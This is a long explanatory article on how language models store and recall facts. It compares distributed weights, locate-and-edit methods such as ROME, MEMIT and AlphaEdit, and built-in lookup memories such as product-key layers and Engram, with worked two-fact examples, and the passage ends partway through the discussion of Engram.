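# Can neural networks store facts as protected units rather than reconstructible patterns?

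## What it means to store a fact as a protected unit

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until the estimates fit an enormous body of text. As a by-product, the weights come to carry a lot of factual information. The model can often correctly answer which company owns a headphone brand, for example, without access to a document or database. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can state from its trained weights alone.

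An ordinary model keeps no separate record of each fact. The weights that produce one answer also help produce millions of others. Reconstruction means producing a fact by combining weights or vectors that many facts share. A protected unit would be a stored fact that an engineer can write, read, change and delete without altering any other fact, and that stays the same when other facts change. The difference matters because reconstruction can also produce answers for which no fact was stored. If a user asks who owns a company that never existed, the same arithmetic can still produce a name.

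Some researchers try to prevent invented answers by editing the weights that seem to store a fact. Others build lookup tables into the network, or keep facts outside it as text or database entries that the model can retrieve. Whether any of these designs can rule out invented answers depends partly on what it means for a network to store a fact.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector, the token's hidden state, then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add to the hidden state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual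 Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for token i at layer ℓ as

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ),

where a is the attention output and m the feed-forward output. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the final hidden state. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

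Geva and colleagues studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly (here with "Apple"). Then they blocked attention between chosen tokens and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They found that early feed-forward layers added many attributes of the company to the hidden state of the subject's last token, "Music". Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reached the end of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracted the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The extraction step appeared in about 70% of predictions.

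*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) uses an idealized example to show what the feed-forward layers contribute. In "Michael Jordan plays", one set of weights combines the signals for "Michael" and "Jordan" into a signal for the basketball player. Another set multiplies that signal by stored numbers and adds the result to the hidden state, which raises the signals for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In the simplest case, a single weight could carry the association. Beckmann adds that the operation recalls whatever association the model learned in training, whether or not it is correct.

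The layers that matter most for recalling facts vary between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT models but found that early attention layers mattered more in models based on Qwen. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) question the idea that feed-forward layers work as lookup tables. In the small transformers they trained on artificial facts, each subject's initial vector held all its attributes, superimposed on one another, and the feed-forward layer only selected the one the prompt asked for. When they froze that layer and gave the subjects suitable vectors for an entirely new set of facts, it still selected the right attributes without retraining.

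A database stores the same fact as a row with "Beats Music" in one column and "Apple" in another. A query finds the row and copies out the cell, or returns nothing if no row matches. Deleting the row leaves the neighbouring rows unchanged. Softmax cannot return an empty result, because it spreads probability over the vocabulary whatever the hidden state contains. A model can learn to decline to answer when it finds no adequate support, but "I don't know" is then another string of tokens that must be more probable than the alternatives.

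The effect appears early in training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on invented biographies. As soon as the models began to answer correctly about individual people, they also began to give overconfident wrong answers about people not in the data. Their confidence was lower for these people than for those in the data, so the models had some signal that a person was absent, but it did not prevent the wrong answers.

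Psychologists drew a similar contrast long before language models. Frederic Bartlett argued in 1932 that people rebuild a memory from general expectations instead of replaying a recording. In neuroscience, the theory of complementary learning systems holds that the brain stores memories in both ways. According to the summary in *Attention Is Not Retention* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026), the hippocampus quickly stores single episodes in sparse, well-separated patterns, while the neocortex slowly extracts regularities into overlapping ones. The theory has inspired some engineering designs, but it cannot settle whether a given network mixes its facts, because that depends on the network's arithmetic.

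### What counts as fabrication

A fabrication is a specific factual statement that is false or unsupported when checked against a reference, either the training data or the store the system was given. A store is any collection of entries, inside or outside the network, that a model reads facts from. The definition has to include the reference because the same statement can be a fabrication relative to one reference but not another.

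*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. In the first, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model fabricates a description of its unique collections of novels. In the second, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was wrong by late 2024, but it was not a fabrication because it matched the training data.

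A store can likewise be faithful to its source and still return a false statement. Faithfulness means that an answer agrees with the evidence the model was given, whether or not that evidence is true. Suppose a document places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, and a system must answer from that document. If it answers "Cape Town", the answer is false but faithful, and the error was made by whoever wrote or chose the document. If it answers "Paris", the answer is true but unfaithful.

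Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination, a wider term than fabrication. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, define it as a claim that is false according to a stated reference and a stated rule for conflicts between sources. In one of their examples, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply would be an error in a test of summarization but not in a test of general knowledge, so the rule has to be set before the reply can be judged. Under their definition, a claim that the reference cannot settle counts as "unknown". The definition of fabrication used here is stricter and includes any specific claim with no support, even if it happens to be true, because a lucky guess would otherwise count as a stored fact.

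### A memory with two facts in it

The simplest network memory is a single matrix, small enough to check by hand. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, credit the construction to Kohonen in 1972. Each fact consists of a key, which is its address, and a value, which is the content stored there. Writing a fact means multiplying its value by its key to form a grid of numbers, then adding that grid to the matrix. Reading a fact means multiplying the matrix by its key.

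Take two facts. The key k₁ stands for "owner of Beats Music" and its value v₁ for "Apple". The key k₂ stands for "owner of Instagram" and v₂ for "Meta". The memory is

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ, with k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.8, 0.6).

Both keys have length one, but they point in similar directions, and their dot product is 0.8. So a query with k₁ gives

Mk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) = v₁ + 0.8v₂.

The query for Apple returns Apple's value plus a large part of Meta's. Zahn and colleagues split the result the same way, into a signal (v₁) and interference (0.8v₂). Interference is the change in what a query returns for one fact when other facts are stored in the same weights.

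Suppose the query q = (0.6, 0.8) represents the owner of a company that isn't in the memory. Its dot products with the two stored keys are 0.6 and 0.96, so the memory returns 0.6v₁ + 0.96v₂, whereas a dictionary would report that it has no entry. If a final step picks the stored value with the highest score, the answer is "Meta". If v₁ and v₂ have length one and are at right angles, this invented answer wins by 0.36, while the correct answer to the Beats question wins by only 0.2. Anyone who treated the size of the lead as a measure of confidence would trust the wrong answer more.

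Orthogonal keys, whose dot product is zero, solve the first problem. With k₂ = (0, 1), the query k₁ returns exactly v₁ and k₂ returns exactly v₂. But Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that d dimensions hold at most d orthogonal keys, and past that number a query returns a mixture. Orthogonal keys also don't help detect when a fact is absent. The query q, which matches neither key, now returns 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂, and this vector can't be distinguished from a genuine value by its length because the two are the same length.

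A better rule for writing to the memory helps only partly. Schlag and colleagues proposed one that reads what the memory currently returns for a key, then replaces that with the new value. Suppose we apply it at full strength to the original overlapping keys, with Apple already stored. The memory returns 0.8v₁ for k₂, so the rule adds (v₂ − 0.8v₁)k₂ᵀ. The Instagram query then returns exactly v₂, but the Beats query returns 0.36v₁ + 0.8v₂, so its top-scoring answer switches from Apple to Meta.

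One can instead solve for both values together by least squares, as *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) does for non-orthogonal keys, following Kohonen. Two dimensions are just enough to read both facts exactly. The unstored key still returns a blend, about −0.47v₁ + 1.33v₂, and adding a third fact would generally make the readings inexact.

### Why overlap often does no harm

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for directions that barely overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that n dimensions allow only n orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. Networks can therefore use overlapping directions to represent more items than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. One of the paper's small networks fitted five items into two dimensions by arranging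 them as a pentagon. It did so only when the items were rarely active and so seldom interfered with each other.

How much interference distorts stored items also depends on how the network reads them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze two rarely active items that share one dimension. Any linear reader leaves at least half the variation in each item unexplained. A reader that cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, because one item can use the positive half of the line and the other the negative half. Overlap also need not involve every neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with directions extracted by separately trained tools.

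A memory can store more facts when reading it only requires the correct answer to score highest. Barnfield and colleagues proved that, for random keys and values, some d × d matrix can rank every correct answer first if d² exceeds about 2n log n, where n is the number of facts, and that no matrix can below that threshold. The result holds in the limit of large d, but applying it directly to d = 1,000 gives about 46,500 facts, compared with 1,000 for orthogonal keys. By the same calculation, the plain sum of products provably stores about 13,000. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) puts the ratio of noise to signal in such a memory at roughly the number of facts divided by the key's dimensions, so at 13,000 facts the noise would be about thirteen times as strong as the signal. The right answer still scores highest because the noise spreads over many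 directions and no single wrong answer picks up enough of it.

So a network can answer thousands of questions correctly while holding no fact separately, which makes high accuracy poor evidence that its facts are protected. The calculation also assumes random keys, but real keys cluster. Zahn and colleagues observe that "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is a city in France" must lie close together in a trained network, because the network relies on that closeness to generalize. Some networks also store relations they were not trained on. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorize the links of a graph and found that the learned vectors also reflected distances between points that never appeared together. This helps with reasoning across several links but makes retrieval approximate,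 and the researchers suggest it may limit editing and deletion.

### Five tests

"Protected" can mean several things, and the two-fact memory is enough to show how they differ. The table compares the plain sum of products with an ordinary dictionary on five tests.

| Test | What must hold | Matrix, overlapping keys | Matrix, orthogonal keys | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated writing | Adding or changing one fact leaves the answers for all other stored facts as they were | Fails | Passes | Passes |
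| Exact reading | A stored key returns its own value with nothing mixed in | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reported absence | A key with no entry produces a report of no entry | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Faithful output | The final text states the value that the lookup returned | Depends on what writes the text | Depends on what writes the text | Depends on what writes the text |
| Complete removal | After deletion nothing in the system yields the fact, and other facts stay intact | Needs an exact copy of the value | Passes, given the key | Passes |

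If the keys are orthogonal, an engineer can remove a fact by reading out v₂ and subtracting v₂k₂ᵀ, which leaves Apple untouched. If the keys overlap, the same procedure reads out a mixture, and subtracting that mixture shrinks Apple to 0.36 of its strength. To delete the fact cleanly, the engineer would need a copy of v₂ from another source, and a trained language model doesn't come with a list of its contents.

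Real designs pass some of these tests and fail others. Editing a model's weights may correct one fact but disturb others. A hash table, which computes an exact address from the key, can report that a fact is absent, but it may miss a stored fact when the question is worded differently. A text archive lets an editor replace one document without changing the others, but the model may still write something that the document does not contain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, classify memories by storage location, persistence, write path and access method, but a memory in any of their categories could pass or fail most of these tests.

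Whether a system passes also depends on what counts as part of it. An external store may delete an entry completely while the language model that reads from it still contains the same fact in its weights from training. The store then passes the test of complete removal, but the system as a whole fails. A system that passed all five tests would reproduce its store exactly, including any errors people had entered.

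## The view that facts already have findable places in the weights

Many researchers who correct facts in neural networks conclude that ordinary training already puts facts in places that an engineer can find, so a model would need no added memory. Since 2022, researchers have made thousands of corrections by changing a small part of a network, which would be impossible if every fact were spread evenly over the whole of it. In these methods, called locate-and-edit, they find where a model seems to hold a fact, then change those weights directly. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still states the usual premise that feed-forward layers often store factual knowledge as keys and values.

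### From key-value memories to single neurons

The premise comes from the shape of the feed-forward layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote its output, leaving out a constant, as

f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ,

where x is the vector entering the layer and f turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron i compares x with its key kᵢ and adds its value vᵢ in proportion to the match. The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recognizable pattern for every neuron. One responded to passages about television shows, another to text ending in a range of times.

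Few of these patterns were facts, and a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction did not match that of any single neuron in it. A layer can therefore work as a memory even if no single neuron holds the answer.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT, a model that fills in blanks, for neurons tied to specific facts. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal level in small steps and added up the effect on the probability of "Dublin". They kept the neurons that scored highly across most rewordings of the prompt, which left about four per fact. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%.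 Setting neurons chosen only for being very active to zero lowered that probability by 1.5%.

The average of four neurons per fact is partly a result of the method, because the researchers adjusted their cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Two facts with the same relation also shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, so a change made for Ireland's capital could affect another country's. A 29% drop leaves most of the probability in place, which suggests that much of the fact was stored elsewhere.

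More recent evidence is stronger. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a search through seven models for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to one person or thing however the prompt describes it. In Qwen2.5-7B, silencing one cell erased what the model could recall about its entity but left its recall of other entities intact. For most entities, activating a single cell was enough for the model to recall correct facts about them, even if the prompt never mentioned them. The effects varied between model families. However, each cell corresponds to an entity rather than a single fact, so silencing the cell for Michael Jordan would erase the model's recall of his sport, team and birthplace together.

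### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known method for finding where a model recalls a fact. The method runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model loses most of its information about the subject. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one saved hidden state, for one token at one layer, and let the model compute the rest. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information the answer depended on.

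Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss. At that token, restoring only the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

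"Place" is a loose term here. The last two figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. There were also exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows". In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) applied the method to judgments of whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. They found a pattern only after training the models on the task, when effects appeared at the subject, verb and object.

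### How ROME writes one fact

Tracing shows where information passes through, but it doesn't show that anyone can change the fact there. Meng and colleagues tested that with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, W, as a linear memory of the same kind as the two-fact example. A key is now the whole pattern of activations across the layer's neurons, so a fact's "place" is a direction in a layer and not a neuron. The method needs three ingredients:

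- k\* is the key for the subject. The researchers put the subject's name after 50 short random texts, read the neuron activations at its last token, and average them.
- v\* is the value for the new fact. They search by gradient descent for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the subject otherwise stays what it was.
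- C summarizes the keys already in use. If the columns of K are those keys, C = KKᵀ. Nobody has a list of the keys, so the researchers estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

Let V hold the values that belong to K. ROME assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit between them, which means

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The new matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while returning exactly v\* for k\*. So the task is to minimize ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k\* = v\*. Adding a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

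W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. C is symmetric, so if it has an inverse,

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by k\* and requiring the result to be v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The numerator is the difference between the desired value and the value the layer currently returns. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that the layer returns exactly the desired value.

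Take the earlier memory, with Beats Music at (1, 0) and Instagram at (0.8, 0.6), and suppose W returns Apple and Meta exactly. An editor wants Sony to own Beats. If C is the identity matrix I, the denominator is 1 and the update becomes

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ.

The reading at any other key k then changes by k\*·k times the edit. For Instagram, k\*·k is 0.8, so its reading changes from Meta to Meta + 0.8(Sony − Apple). If the values have length one and are at right angles to each other, Meta still scores highest, but its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Another edit to Sony at an equally close key could change the answer to Sony.

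Setting C = I takes no account of which keys are in use. If C is computed from the two stored keys instead, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −1.33). Its dot product with Instagram's key is zero, so the edit leaves Instagram's output unchanged. The edit instead disturbs keys outside the sample, such as (0, 1), whose output didn't change when C was I but now changes by −1.33 times the edit. In a real layer the sample contains far more keys than there are dimensions, so ROME can only keep the total disturbance small.

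### Three measures of an edit

Researchers judge edits by three measures. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new fact when prompted with the wording used in the edit. Generalization is how often it gives the new fact when the question is rephrased. Locality, which some papers call specificity, is how often the model still answers questions outside the edit's scope as it did before.

Meng and colleagues built a test set, CounterFact, from 21,919 deliberately false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. A model is unlikely to have learned these in training, so a success must come from the edit. The scoring is lenient, because an edit counts as effective if the new answer is more probable than the old one, and locality counts as intact if the old answer is more probable for similar subjects, such as other physicists. A model that had lost all the relevant information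 would therefore score about 50%.

With one edit at a time in GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 100.0% efficacy and 96.4% generalization, while locality fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. The edited model described Curie as a physician in several contexts and left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged. Editing through knowledge neurons reached only 28.7% efficacy, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. The researchers also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position. It worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, the same location that tracing had identified. This agreement between two methods is probably the best argument that facts have findable places, although later tests have raised doubts about whether an edit changes the stored fact or only overrides it.

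### Many edits at once

ROME's edits interfere with each other. In GPT-J it worked well for up to ten edits but had begun to deteriorate by 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed its successor, MEMIT, to write thousands of facts together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the two methods pursue the same goal, but MEMIT replaces the exact constraint with a least-squares compromise. For new keys K₁, the change to a layer is

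Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here R is the gap between the wanted and current values, and C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly the method protects old facts.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, and the method reruns the model to measure how much is still missing. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remainder, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The method's success fits a conjecture from the ROME paper that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, and it means that whoever makes the edit largely chooses where the fact is stored.

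Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to turn the protection of old facts into a guarantee. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and look for directions that none of these keys use, known as the null space. A projection matrix P then removes every part of an update that lies outside those directions. If PK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the layer returns the same values for all the sampled keys, however large the edit.

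In the two-fact memory, the only direction that Instagram's key doesn't use is (0.6, −0.8). Beats Music's key partly points that way, so an update along it can change Apple to Sony without changing Instagram's reading. But the two stored keys together use both dimensions, so protecting both makes any edit impossible. Real layers come close to this. Fang and colleagues note that truly unused directions are rare, so they accept any direction whose eigenvalue, a measure of how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01.

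The proof therefore covers the edited matrix's output for the sampled keys and their combinations, provided the unused directions really are unused. It doesn't cover facts whose keys point in other directions. The projection doesn't protect earlier edits, which have only a penalty term to protect them. The cut-off leaves even the sampled facts slightly exposed, and *BetaEdit* (2026) shows that each edit leaks a little into them and that the leaks accumulate. The proof also doesn't apply if the method has picked the wrong token or layer for the key.

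The original papers report these results on CounterFact, in percent:

| Method and model | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 (78.1) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 (83.5) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 (83.5) |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 (89.5) |
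| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 (89.5) |

AlphaEdit lost more than 20 points of locality despite its proof. Results also depend on the model. MEMIT failed in Llama 3 after 2,000 edits but reached 98.6% efficacy in GPT-J after the same edits.

### Where editing stands in 2026

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's three main scores at 2,000 edits, then tested larger numbers of edits. At 5,000, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested, no better than chance. At 10,000, it had recovered to 98% in GPT-J, for reasons they couldn't establish, but stayed below 50% in two of the others. AlphaEdit also failed in Phi-3 and Gemma-2. In Gemma-2, the likely cause is a step after the feed-forward layer that rescales its output, which the method's algebra doesn't account for. Even at 2,000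 edits, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, and the researchers could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

A newer method, ALOE, gives each edit its own address. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, argue that editors have concentrated on what to write and neglected when the edit should apply. Their edited layer computes

Wh + Ug(h),

where h is the layer's input, the columns of U are the changes to make, and g(h) contains one gate per edit. A gate opens when h points in nearly the same direction as that edit's address, and otherwise it is exactly zero. The researchers train the addresses on rephrasings that should open the gate and on questions that should not, including other questions about the same subject.

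ALOE was tested on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 839 edits from CounterFact and 1,266 and 1,301 from two other test sets. The scoring was stricter than CounterFact's original method because the model had to produce the exact answer. Efficacy ranged from 0.955 to 0.999 and locality from 0.981 to 1.000. Generalization was only 0.217 to 0.472, so the edited models answered fewer than half of the rephrased questions correctly. The gates explain most of these failures. In one model, the matching gate opened to 0.86 on average for the original wording but to 0.06 for rephrasings. With AlphaEdit, by contrast, Llama 3.1 answered 81% of CounterFact's rephrased questions correctly, but locality fell to 0.325.

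ALOE comes closer to protected units than the earlier editors do by storing the new fact in an added slot with its own address. It does not find where training put the old fact, which remains in the frozen weights W. The best locality in this line of work thus comes from something like a small lookup table inside the layer. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* that changing one fact in the original weights can distort the vectors of other entities. Whether the consequences of an edited fact change along with it is a separate question.

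### What the editors claim about fabrication

Fang and colleagues present editing as a response to hallucination, and it can correct an error that someone has already noticed, such as the wrong owner of a company. None of these researchers claims that editing stops a model from inventing answers to other questions. Meng and colleagues write in the ROME paper that even after a successful edit, the model "will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence". Both the ROME and MEMIT papers warn against treating language models as an authoritative source of facts.

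The two-fact memory shows why a perfect edit would not help. Even with both facts stored exactly, it returned "Meta" for a company it didn't contain. After an edit that changes Beats Music's owner to Sony and leaves Instagram untouched, the same query returns −0.47 Sony + 1.33 Meta, so the invented answer is still "Meta". An editor could write "unknown" as the value for that one key, but would have to do the same for every subject the model has learned nothing about, and nobody can list all of those subjects.

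## The view that networks need a built-in lookup memory

ALOE, the editor with the best locality, adds a small lookup table to a trained model. Other researchers build a much larger table into the network before training, and their main argument for it is efficiency.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a transformer has no lookup operation, so it must "simulate retrieval through computation". The paper illustrates this with the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", using an earlier study that translated a model's hidden states into words. At the token "Wales", layers 1 and 2 represented only the country. By layer 4 the hidden state described a royal title, and it did not describe Diana herself until layer 6. The result is the same every time the name appears, so the model uses six layers to rebuild what a table could supply in one step.

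Making room for more facts in a standard feed-forward layer also increases the computation needed for every token, because the layer uses all its weights to process each one. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, point out that celebrities' birthdays and capital cities are simple associations, which a lookup table could store with less computation.

### How a memory layer works

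A memory layer takes the place of a feed-forward layer. It contains a large table of slots, each with one key and one value, and the network learns both in training. For a query q, which the layer computes from the token's hidden state, Berges and colleagues define the output y in three steps:

I = the k slots whose keys have the largest dot products with q

s = softmax of those k dot products

y = the sum of sᵢvᵢ over the slots i in I

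With k = 1, this layer handles the two-fact example better than the matrix did. The query for Beats Music scores 1 against its own key and 0.8 against Instagram's. The layer selects only the first slot, so softmax gives it a weight of 1 and the output is exactly Apple's value. An engineer could replace that value with Sony's without affecting the Instagram query, even though the two keys overlap.

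Real memory layers select more than one slot, partly because the network has to learn the keys. If only one slot is selected, its weight is always 1, so a small change to its key doesn't change the output and training has no signal for improving the key. With k = 2, the Beats query returns 0.55 Apple + 0.45 Meta. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) used k = 32 and four heads, which are separate queries whose outputs the layer adds together, so a single token could read 128 slots.

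The layer also can't indicate that a fact is missing. The query (0.6, 0.8), for a company that isn't in the memory, selects Instagram's slot when k = 1 and returns Meta's value at full strength. As in the model's final step, softmax can't return an empty result, even when the best keys match poorly. Berges and colleagues tried adding one fixed slot to every selection, which could in principle take the weight when nothing else matched. They meant it as an anchor for training but left it out because it slowed training and didn't consistently help larger models.

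### Product keys

A table with a million slots takes little compute to use only if the layer can find the best keys without checking them all. Lample and colleagues solved this with product keys. They split the query into two halves and keep two lists of half-keys. Any half-key from the first list can join any from the second to make a full key, so two lists of 1,024 half-keys each address 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 slots.

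The score of a full key is the sum of its two half-scores, so the layer picks the 32 best half-keys from each list and compares only their 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. The 32 best full keys must be among these, because if a half-key is not in the top 32 of its list, each of those 32, paired with the same other half, would make a full key that scores at least as well. This exact search takes about a thousandth of the operations needed to check every key. In tests on news text, a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer predicted words better than a 24-layer transformer without one, and ran twice as fast.

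With product keys, however, slots share parts of their addresses. Each half-key belongs to 1,024 full keys, so changing a half-key moves the addresses of 1,024 slots. Each slot has its own value, so values are safer to change than keys when adding facts.

### Meta's results in 2024

Berges and colleagues at Meta showed in December 2024 that memory layers could improve larger models. Their best design shared one table among three layers. They tested it on the TriviaQA question set and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. A table of about a million slots raised the score from 7.7 to 18.8 in a model with 134 million parameters, and from 17.7 to 28.1 in one with 373 million.

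These comparisons keep computation roughly equal but not size, because the table brought the smaller model to 937 million parameters. The researchers therefore also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which has several parallel feed-forward layers (the experts) and sends each token through only some of them. This model had 984 million parameters and scored 13.1, so extra parameters explain only part of the gain.

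With 64 million slots, or 128 billion memory parameters, a model with a 1.3-billion-parameter base scored 62.1, close to the 64.0 of Llama 2 7B, which was trained with ten times as much computation. The gain was smaller with an 8-billion-parameter base, where adding a table raised the score from 63.6 to 68.2. Replacing more than about three feed-forward layers made the models worse, so the table could not fully replace ordinary weights.

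F1 rewards correct answers but doesn't distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that makes something up. Berges and colleagues mention reducing hallucinations only as a hope for future learning methods.

### Engram

DeepSeek's Engram, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in January 2026, takes its addresses from the text instead of the hidden state. At each token, it looks up the last two tokens and the last three, short sequences known as n-grams. Before the lookup, it merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model with an Engram table, this leaves 99,092 distinct tokens. They can form nearly ten billion pairs, too many for each to have its own row.

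Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn an n-gram into a row number. It has eight for each n-gram length, and each has its own table. The version in the original paper fetches 16 rows per token and joins them into one vector, e. A gate then compares e with the hidden state h:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W₁e) / √d)

Here W₁ is a learned matrix, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the dimension of h, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The module multiplies α by W₂e, where W₂ is another learned matrix. If the retrieved content doesn't fit the context, α should be close to zero. The module then blends in the results for a few earlier tokens and adds the outcome to the hidden state, which the later layers process as usual.

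Because the addresses depend only on the text, the computer can fetch the rows before the layer uses them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor, and this slowed the model by less than 3%.

They also trained two models, each with 27 billion parameters and the same amount of computation. One was a mixture-of-experts model. In the other, they moved 5.7 billion parameters from the experts to an Engram table, close to the split that had worked best in smaller trials. The table raised the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 57.4 to 60.4, and the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9.

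The gains were smaller on questions that mainly require recall. The score on TriviaQA rose from 48.8 to 50.7, and the score on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and works, rose from 19.2 to 19.4. These results support the argument about wasted computation better than the idea that a table lets a model of the same size remember more. So does a comparison of hidden states, in which those at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the other model.

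### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues then switched Engram off in the trained model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original score on factual benchmarks and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a supplied passage. They conclude that the model stores its factual knowledge mainly in the table.

They also caution that removing the table can disturb the other layers, because the model never ran without it in training. They therefore focus on the two groups of tasks where the effect was clearest.

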